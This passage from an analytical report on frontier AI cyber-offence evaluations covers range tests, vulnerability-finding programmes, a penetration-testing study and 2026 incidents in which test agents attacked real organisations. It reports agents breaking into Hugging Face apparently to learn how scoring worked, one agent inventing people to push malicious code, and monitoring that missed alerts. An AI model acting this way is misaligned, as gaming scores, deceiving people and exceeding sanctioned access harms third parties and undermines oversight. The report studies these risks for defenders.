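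### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC published its own statement the same day, calling the models' performance "a significant step up in cyber-capability", Engadget reports. Peter Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove the models could beat every hardened organisation or a capable security team.

He did not consider those limits reassuring, and noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. According to Diario TI, he also said that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time.

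The test cannot show what share of British company networks the newest models could compromise, because all twelve successes were on one network and so count as a single observation for this purpose. Even if AISI had picked that network at random from all hardened networks, one success out of one would be compatible with any true share from 2.5% upwards. Haigh's warning that some company networks may be vulnerable rests mainly on what the NCSC sees in its dealings with British organisations.

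Having a SOC does not guarantee that a firm would do better than Zero Energy did. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on two exercises in which human red teams (authorised attackers) from the US agency CISA tried to break into critical infrastructure operators. They gained domain-level control in both organisations, and only one of the two SOCs detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases cannot show how common such failures are, and the attackers were skilled people rather than AI agents. Still, the SOC made no difference in one organisation, whereas critics who point to Zero Energy's lack of a SOC sometimes write as if adding one would settle the outcome.

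Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. If the security manager chose last year to keep the old servers from the merger because only a rare expert could exploit them, she should reconsider that decision too, now that an agent can do expert work for a few hundred dollars. Haigh also advised organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and to assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside.

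Citing AISI's work, Haigh puts open-weight models four to six months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, between January and March 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, between March and May. Haigh says only "during 2027", which is wiser, since AISI had warned in July that the recent gap does not show how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump in capability.

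### How others described the test

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, stressed how surprising the results were. The institute went further on its blog, calling the rate of progress since April "striking" and saying there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. The first claim describes AISI's results. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a lack of evidence for a slowdown is not evidence that rapid progress will continue.

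Mathur, a technology editor, began with practitioners' usual objection that breaking into a network is different from being given a starting point inside it. He still concluded that the remaining barriers, such as safeguards and security teams, might not stop an attack. AISI had listed those barriers as important, but Zero Energy measured none of them, so his conclusion needs support from other evidence.

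His article also mistakenly called Zero Energy a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI had described The Last Ones. Zero Energy had several controls that many companies lack, and a reader who believes it was weakly defended will think that the models only repeated their spring success.

### Why commercial defences are hard to reproduce

Endpoint protection usually works differently in a range than in a company, even if the product is identical. Many commercial products send suspicious files and activity records to the vendor's servers, where larger systems analyse them. But evaluators who test a dangerous model want a network with no outside connection. Zero Energy had no internet access, so any part of a product that depends on the vendor's servers would not have worked.

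Companies also often buy a managed service along with the software, in which the vendor's analysts watch the alerts of many customers and telephone a customer whose network shows signs of an attack. If an agent tries a new payload at one firm and the product catches it, the vendor can block that payload everywhere within hours. In an isolated range, a failed attempt affects only that run. Real criminals can avoid some of this blocking by buying the same product and practising against it offline.

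Vendors constantly change their detection rules, which also makes models harder to compare. If evaluators freeze a security product at one version, it soon becomes easier to defeat than the version companies use. But if they let it update, a model tested in December faces different defenses from one tested in September, and evaluators can't tell from the scores which model is better.

Some protections do not run properly on simulated machines. Credential Guard creates its isolated compartment with virtualisation, the same technique that lets one physical computer act as many. A cyber range already consists of virtual machines, so Credential Guard has to run as one layer of virtualisation inside another. AISI left it out because this did not work well, so the range lacked a defence that an attacker would meet on many real networks.

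The lack of ordinary staff makes intrusions harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. Some products raise an alert when an account departs from its employee's usual behaviour, and a range has no usual behaviour to compare against. But a range also has far fewer false alarms. If an intrusion at a firm sets off five alerts in a day, among a thousand harmless ones, and analysts examine a hundred at random, they would see at least one of the five only about 41% of the time. Real analysts do better because they start with the alerts that look most serious. On an empty range, they could read all five. Adding a SOC to a range without also simulating the daily work of a few hundred people could therefore make defenders look better than they are.

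Agents compromised Zero Energy despite its endpoint protection, and agents also got past the protection on individual machines in the AgentCyberRange tests. Neither result shows how often an agent would get past a commercial product backed by the vendor's servers and analysts.

### Ranges with an active defender

Other researchers have studied defense by building ranges in which software responds during an attack. These experiments show what a defended range needs, but they mostly test how well an automated defender performs, so they do not measure what the Astra models could do against one.

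*BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an AI system that defends two simulated companies. Each has a Windows domain with two domain controllers, separate subnets for departments such as finance and engineering, and an industrial control system reachable only through a single gateway. The attacker tries to find financial documents. The defender can see the state of the industrial process but, like a human analyst, has to infer how far the attacker has got in the office network from signals on the machines and in the traffic.

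The researchers avoided the problem of commercial products by using two free ones: Security Onion, which collects and searches records from across the network, and Velociraptor, which gathers evidence from individual machines. Other teams can therefore rebuild the set-up and check the results, though a company with a commercial product might detect either more or less.

Unlike Zero Energy, BlueSTAR deliberately includes a faulty setting in the system that issues digital certificates, which attackers can abuse to gain access. The researchers chose this flaw because SpecterOps had found it in most of the real corporate certificate systems it documented. Planting it makes the attack easier than on Zero Energy, but possibly closer to an attack on an average firm. AISI's design is better for testing whether a model can discover a route that experts missed, while BlueSTAR is better for testing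 whether a defender can cope with the mistakes that companies actually make.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a second experiment, which used a network of 37 machines, most of them running Windows. The network's fictional owner orders spare parts and keeps maintenance and salary records. A defending agent had to protect the network from an automated red team for two hours. The researchers chose two hours because the red team needed about that long to reach its goals without defences, so a defender could do well just by slowing the attack. A similar test of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to last much longer, since its median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours.

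The monitoring machines were in a separate subnet that neither the attacker nor the defender could enter, so that the experiment would not disturb the logs. This was sensible for research, but it meant the attacker could not switch off the monitoring first, as attackers may try to do in real intrusions.

The researchers instructed the defender to minimise the combined operational costs of the attack and the defence, a constraint that most ranges omit. If only the attack's costs counted, the best strategy would be to disconnect every machine at the first alert, which would stop almost any intruder but also halt the company's business. A security manager faces the same choice when she has to decide whether one odd login justifies shutting down the payroll server.

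## Tests on real software and live networks

Whoever builds a range decides what an intruder can find in it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the owners of real software and networks for permission to attack them. But the owners then know that an attack is coming, limit what the attacker may do and often decide which results to publish.

### Flaws found under Project Glasswing

The best-known effort of this kind is Project Glasswing, in which makers of important software searched their own code with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations added to the CVE catalogue. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected further growth because a flaw enters the catalogue some time after its discovery.

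Searches of Firefox with two different models allow a rough comparison. Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, while one with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Bruce Schneier, who had called the launch of Mythos Preview a PR play, nonetheless described 271 as "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

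The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla also said it had seen no bug an elite human researcher could not have found. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that the model found no new kind of bug. But the number of bugs also matters to attackers and defenders, because elite researchers are scarce and no team of them had found these 271 before.

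Part of Mozilla's success came from how it used the models. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects had mostly seen AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop" just a few months earlier. Anyone could quickly produce a plausible but wrong report, which a maintainer then had to spend much longer checking. A summary on the AppSec Adventures blog, under the same title, says Mozilla credits its progress to both better models and better scaffolds. Its agents now write and run a test case for each suspected flaw, which filters out many mistakes before a person looks at them. The flaws Mozilla described include some that were 15 years old and several that allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox.

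Epoch also collected statements from other partners. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said that advanced models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. Amazon's cloud division found further improvements to make in some of its best-tested code. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could chain several low-severity bugs into a serious exploit. If so, organisations that rate each flaw separately and postpone fixing the minor ones may be underestimating their risk.

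Repairs have not kept pace with discoveries. By early June, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. They had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97, or about 6%.

### Skill or spending

Epoch AI was unsure how much of the rise in recorded flaws came from a better model and how much from extra money. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had started a similar programme, Daybreak.

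Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and each run of an older model has a 0.1% chance of finding any particular one. The model would find about 95 flaws in 100 runs and about 330 in 400 runs. A newer model that is four times as likely to find each flaw per run would also find about 330 in 100 runs. Using more runs or the newer model would therefore multiply the number of discoveries by about 3.5, close to the increase that Epoch measured in May. Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell which change produced the increase.

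To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run both models on the same version of the same code with the same budget. The Firefox figures come close to such a test, but Mozilla had improved its scaffold between the two searches and may have searched for longer the second time. On the other hand, Opus 4.6 went first, when the easier flaws had not yet been found. The gap between 22 and 271 is so large that the later model's greater skill probably explains part of it, though nobody can say how much.

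Some of the rise would have happened without any of these models. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites official US figures showing that submissions to the CVE catalogue grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. In the first quarter of 2026, before Glasswing began, submissions were already about a third higher than a year earlier. Assuming the 21 organisations would have seen the same growth anyway, their April figure was about 82% higher than expected and their May figure about 172% higher, a jump far too large to be ordinary growth.

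Epoch thought Mythos Preview's clearer advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. Skill at building exploits helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows what an attacker could do with it.

### What Mythos Preview found in curl

Sceptics often cite the experience of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was promised access to the model, waited for weeks, and then accepted someone else's offer to run it for him. The resulting report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

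After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one of the five and rated it low. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the last was an ordinary bug. Epoch counted all four as false positives. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as security problems, and Stenberg found hardly any mistakes among those. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than earlier tools.

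Over the previous eight to ten months, earlier AI scanners from Aisle, Zeropath and OpenAI had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes to curl, including repairs of perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Any later tool would have found less. Stenberg acknowledged this and added that Mythos might be much better on other programs. He also called AI tools "significantly better" than any traditional code analysers and warned that projects that don't use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find.

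The Mythos scan missed flaws in curl that other searchers found within weeks. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that in late June the project released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low. One of them dated from 2001. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, credits Aisle with six.

In the discussion of the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Aisle's Stanislav Fort argued that his company had "clearly outperformed Mythos" on curl. Aisle's system did find more there, but the company had already worked on curl for months, while Anthropic's model had one scan, run by one person. The Glasswing totals have the same weakness, but here the unequal effort favours the sceptics.

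Stenberg's verdict in May now looks less final. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher, Luna Tong, reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. She had found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that examines open-source software. In an article on the flaw, Stenberg explains that when curl uploads a file to a malicious server, the server can make curl keep using memory it has already released. This can reveal where curl keeps its data, which defeats address randomisation, and let the server run its own code on the user's machine.

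The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. It rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical because an attack would work only under unusual conditions. For example, the victim has to upload a file of about the right size, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes of memory for the payload. Stenberg expects most attempts would only crash the program.

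In November OSS Scanner sent the project 45 more claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and said three were not bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability.

These figures help answer the question Schneier and David Lie raised in April about how often the models flag sound code. Of the 45 reports, 40 were false alarms in the sense that the claimed vulnerability turned out not to be one, but only four identified no real problem. The curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it would probably have confirmed more of the reports a year earlier. Even so, the tool's severity ratings were much less reliable here than Mythos Preview's were in the sample that Anthropic's contractors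 reviewed. The samples differ, though, because 44 of the 45 curl reports claimed only low severity, where it is hardest to tell a vulnerability from a harmless bug.

By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published in its whole history up to May. Stenberg describes the maintainers as strained and overloaded. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October they have asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more people can help check and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. Public reporting may also be riskier than the flaws' severity suggests, if models can combine minor flaws as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported.

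### Aisle's test of small models

In the test that sceptics cited in April, Aisle gave small models only the code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicised. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models he tried recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. One small open-weight model worked out how an attacker could trigger it, while another called the code "robust".

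The models scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD, but the test contained only faulty code, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored the same. Unlike such a program, the models also explained the flaw and calculated roughly how far an attacker could overrun the memory set aside for the data. To check whether one of the models could recognise sound code, a critic gave it the repaired version of the function, and it still reported a vulnerability.

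Fort then repeated this check with six models, three times each. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model judged both versions correctly in every run, and it failed another of Fort's tests, which was to recognise that a short web program was safe. Many of the largest commercial models failed that test too, so false alarms are not limited to small models.

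The false alarms matter much more when a model has to search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are vulnerable. A model that wrongly flags two thirds of the sound functions will produce about 6,660 false alarms along with the ten real flaws, so a person would have to read hundreds of reports to find one flaw. The rate is probably lower on ordinary functions than on repaired ones, which look very similar to the faulty versions. But even a 1% rate would produce about a hundred false alarms for ten flaws. Nobody has to sort through these reports when the model is given a function already known to be faulty.

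Searching is also harder because whether a function is dangerous often depends on code elsewhere, which can determine, for example, whether an attacker controls the data the function receives. Fort told the models that the FreeBSD data came from the network. In a real search, a model would have to work that out by following the data through many files. A comment on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Fort's test to distinguishing a needle from a single straw.

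Fort answers that the system around the model can do much of this. It can cut a program into pieces, supply the context, have a cheap model examine every piece, and then check the results. He wrote that "a thousand adequate detectives" would find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Aisle's work on live software is better evidence for this than its experiment. By April, outsiders had confirmed more than 180 vulnerabilities that its system had found in over 30 projects. Fort says in a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, that his company and Anthropic each had three FreeBSD vulnerabilities published in the same release cycle. Aisle has an interest in Fort's conclusion, and its system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's. The results therefore show that serious flaws can be found without Mythos Preview, but not that a small model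 is enough.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about exploits. Fort told the models which protections FreeBSD lacked and asked how an attacker could fit a long payload into a small space. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the payload across 15 separate requests. Several suggested other methods, but Fort did not test them. He accepts that this kind of invention sets Mythos Preview apart, which is consistent with its lead on the exploit benchmarks.

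### AI agents and professional testers on a university network

Most of an intruder's work on a network goes beyond finding flaws in a program. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) let people and AI agents attack the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had 12 subnets and about 8,000 machines, most running Unix-based systems. The attackers started with an ordinary student's access.

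The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to work for at least ten hours. They also tested six existing agents and a new scaffold they had built, called ARTEMIS. Its supervisor sends other agents to investigate several targets at once, and a separate component checks findings before submission. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rest. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

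Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the skill it required:

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex (OpenAI's agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | – |
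| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | about $60 |
| CyAgent (an earlier scaffold), GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | – |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends little on how the researchers awarded points, because it would have come second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings. The study's summary mentions the second place and then a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of the cheaper version, which beat only half of the professionals and got nearly half of its findings wrong. The version that came second cost about as much per hour as a professional.

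Two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, the server sent ARTEMIS back to the login page after it tried a default password, but ARTEMIS reported a successful login because the server had replied "OK". A person looking at the screen would have noticed the login page at once.

Because the agents could not use a graphical interface, they missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found. The same limitation helped them once, on an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS, working from a command line, set its software to ignore the problem and broke in.

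The researchers then chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints about them. With enough hints, it found each flaw at least once. When they told it only which machine to examine, it usually failed. Searching was therefore the harder part on this network, much as it is in software.

The study also offers a rare comparison of puzzle scores with performance on a live network. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Puzzles are short enough that a poor scaffold hardly matters, so puzzle scores can greatly underestimate what a model will do with a better one. The scaffold also affected safeguards, as the same Claude model refused the task in Claude Code but not in ARTEMIS.

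The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged activity that they would normally have blocked. The result shows how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses on a real network, but not whether the staff would have stopped them in a real attack. The study also included only ten professionals and one run of each agent, which was too few to test whether the differences in performance were statistically significant.

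The study tested models that are now old. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in 2025, before any model had taken over The Last Ones. A newer model in the same scaffold would probably do better, though the study cannot show how much better.

### AISI searches its own cloud platform

AISI has tried newer models on its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff searched for weaknesses by attacking a separate copy of the platform that held no real data. They assumed that the attacker already had a researcher's access to one machine. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published the results of a similar exercise it carried out with AISI.

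The staff tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. In the second, an agent worked alone inside the copied system and tried to reach information a researcher should not be able to see. In the third, a security specialist directed the model and approved each action.

Having the model read source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but was the least reliable method. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported, or could not be exploited because of a protection elsewhere that the model had not checked. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports were valid, so this method took the most human time, although it was the easiest to start.

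The other two methods both uncovered a serious mistake that nobody had noticed. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other researchers' work and data without those researchers doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the whole attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000.

This result shows that models can also exploit mistakes in the permissions of a real cloud platform, at least from the inside. Tests on Zero Energy could not show this because that network had no cloud services. AISI has not published how many attempts each model made or which model found the five-step attack, so the result is little evidence of how reliably any of them would succeed.

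The exercise also gives some direct evidence about detection, because the copied system had the same monitoring as the real one. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over other accounts' credentials and unexpected network traffic. The security manager's SOC in the first example might have received no alerts if it had only the basic product. The advanced system would have given her analysts a chance to respond, although AISI did not measure whether anyone would have reacted in time.

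### How permission affects the results

An authorised attack is easier than a real one in some ways and harder in others. At the university, staff let through actions that they would otherwise have blocked. But the rules prohibited phishing, locking people out of their accounts and anything that might damage data or interrupt a service. A member of the research team watched every agent and could stop it at any moment. A criminal has no such restrictions and can begin by deceiving an employee. An organisation could get a more realistic result by authorising an attack without telling its security team, but it would then risk the team shutting down something important in response.

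Publication introduces a different bias, because the public accounts of Project Glasswing come from participants that chose to write one. A company that found little has no great reason to announce it, and one that found something embarrassing may prefer to fix it quietly. Stenberg's account is valuable partly because he published a disappointing result and later the full report. CVE counts are less selective, but they also depend on human decisions. Curl, for example, assigns its own CVEs and now rejects some minor issues that it would once have included.

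Authorised tests also change their targets, because owners fix the flaws that testers find. The university had repaired all the reported flaws before Lin and colleagues published, so a model tested there today would face a harder network than the professionals did. Flaws in curl likewise become harder to find with every release. Progress from one model to the next is therefore harder to track on real systems than on fixed ranges and benchmarks. Lin and colleagues propose building copies of real networks that researchers could attack repeatedly.

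## Test agents that reached real organisations

In an authorised test, the owners of a network know that an attack is coming. In 2026, AI agents under test also attacked organisations that had not agreed to a test or prepared for one. Some agents left their test environment, while others worked in one that evaluators had connected to the internet, by mistake or on purpose. These attacks were accidents, not experiments, so the evidence is messy, but it shows how some real defences performed when the defenders had no warning.

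### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym broke into the systems that run Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 of them made contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to read the records, so their numbers are approximate.

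Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, because some ExploitGym flaws cannot lead to a working exploit. These agents looked for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

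OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and copied some private data and four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

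Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had first run code there on Saturday, so they probably had about two days before anyone responded. The company credits the detection to an AI system that sorts its security alerts and had connected several of them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend cover had been weak.

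OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity on the company's own systems. The next day staff connected the activity with Hugging Face, nine days after the agents first ran code there. Staff had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of the service, repaired the weaknesses it knew of, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts much of the blame on monitoring and governance.

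It is unclear whether defenders stopped the attack or it was already ending by itself, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone with more time. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But many agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and the agents' communication dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July. OpenAI did not stop the ExploitGym tests until about a week later.

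During its investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but safeguards stopped commercial models from processing the attack commands in those records. Its staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The restriction is an example of what Dave Chismon of the NCSC meant when he said that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

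### AISI's own incident

Less than two weeks later, AISI had an accident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents the internet access a human attacker would have, so none broke out of the test environment.

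Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its 43 runs and Sol in about 3% of its 35. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 combined runs. The 21% may overestimate the rate for an agent starting afresh, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity.

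In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* (2026) reports that malware from the agents did run in at least 53 repositories on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. AISI calls the real-world effects limited and has found no resulting harm.

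AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Careful maintainers are a real defence that AISI's simulated networks did not include. But maintainers can be overloaded, as curl's are, and tired reviewers are more likely to approve something they should question.

AISI's security team noticed the agents' unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, so some of it had gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

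Even if the agent thought everything was part of the simulation, that cannot fully explain the incident, and a clearer warning would probably not have prevented it. AISI returned Mythos 5 to the situation with a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model attacked just as often. It often agreed that the attack would be harmful and went ahead anyway. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a similar experiment by Anthropic. When Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models.

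### Other cases and the time it took to notice

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anthropic has since described four incidents, all in tests built by the same evaluation partner. Evaluators told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

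OpenAI had a similar accident in a test with the evaluation firm Irregular. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a "basic security vulnerability" in a real website. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Kumari also links a case involving Meta's model Muse Spark to weaknesses in test environments and access controls.

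TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, focuses on delays in detecting and disclosing incidents. It reports that agents running on Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and that Google took about four months to confirm it. OpenAI told Australia about a breach of the online portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days.

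| Who ran the agents | Target | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Administrator-level access; private data and code copied | Victim noticed after about two days; OpenAI made the connection after nine |
| AISI | Open-source project | Maintainer rejected the malicious code | AISI noticed within about three days |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Breached | Up to about three months before disclosure |
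| Google | Three companies | Breached | About four months before Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare portal | Breached | OpenAI told Australia after 84 days |

Of these delays, only the Hugging Face figure shows how long the victim took to notice. The three companies in the Google case may have known months before Google confirmed anything, and Australian officials may have seen something before OpenAI contacted them. But if a victim depends on the developer to tell it, its logs can be deleted before it finds out. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar article. An organisation with that policy would have had six days left to save its records in the Medicare case, and none in the Google case.

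### What the breaches show about real defences

These cases rule out the strongest version of the sceptics' argument, that agents succeed only on networks built for them to attack. Hugging Face had security controls, alerts and people who responded to them, and no evaluator had planted a route through its systems. Agents still gained administrator-level access, apparently before anyone reacted. The intrusion shows that a security team may not help much if an attack starts on a Saturday. It does not quite prove that AI can beat active defenders, because the agents did most of their work while nobody was responding.

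The agents also had advantages that most attackers lack. Evaluators had reduced or switched off the safeguards in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests. OpenAI says that its products' guardrails would have classified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own systems and the GitHub attack. But both companies are vouching for their own products, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out such guardrails.

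The number of agents at Hugging Face was unusual too. Few criminal groups could run hundreds of advanced agents for days, or would want to pay for it. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credits just to investigate the incident. A smaller attack might have failed, or might have succeeded while drawing less attention. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and behaved somewhat cautiously. A criminal who wanted to encrypt the company's files would have done more damage with the same access, but might have set off more alarms.

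These incidents lend some support to practitioners who say that most intruders do not need brilliant exploits. The website in the Irregular test had a basic flaw, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials that people had accidentally left in public. The agents also found previously unknown flaws, particularly in software that OpenAI used internally, so they were not limited to easy targets. The ordinary weaknesses make the results more relevant to other companies, many of which also have exposed credentials and forgotten websites.

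None of this shows how often agents would succeed against companies in general. The targets were not a random sample. The agents picked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about their test, and the agent in AISI's most serious case was looking for a way to complete its task. The public also hears mainly about attempts that worked or were caught. If agents broke into five companies, the announcements would look much the same whether they had tried ten companies or ten thousand, but the risk to any one company would be very different. OpenAI does mention many unsuccessful attempts by its agents. According to the TechRadar article, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author counts more than 80 such cases in total, which suggests that the official list is incomplete.

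An investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That expectation is compatible with the view that OpenAI's monitoring failed. If OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym runs after the June alert and not restarted them, the July attack would probably not have happened. But the agents would have been just as prone to attack, and the next developer's staff might have misread a similar alert in the same way.

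### What the accidents have cost testing

Before AISI resumed most of its tests on 1 October, the NCSC helped it tighten controls on internet access, introduce live monitoring, and revise how it designs tests. Evaluators must now justify internet access each time, and the Astra models attacked Zero Energy entirely offline. Testing offline protects outsiders but is less realistic.

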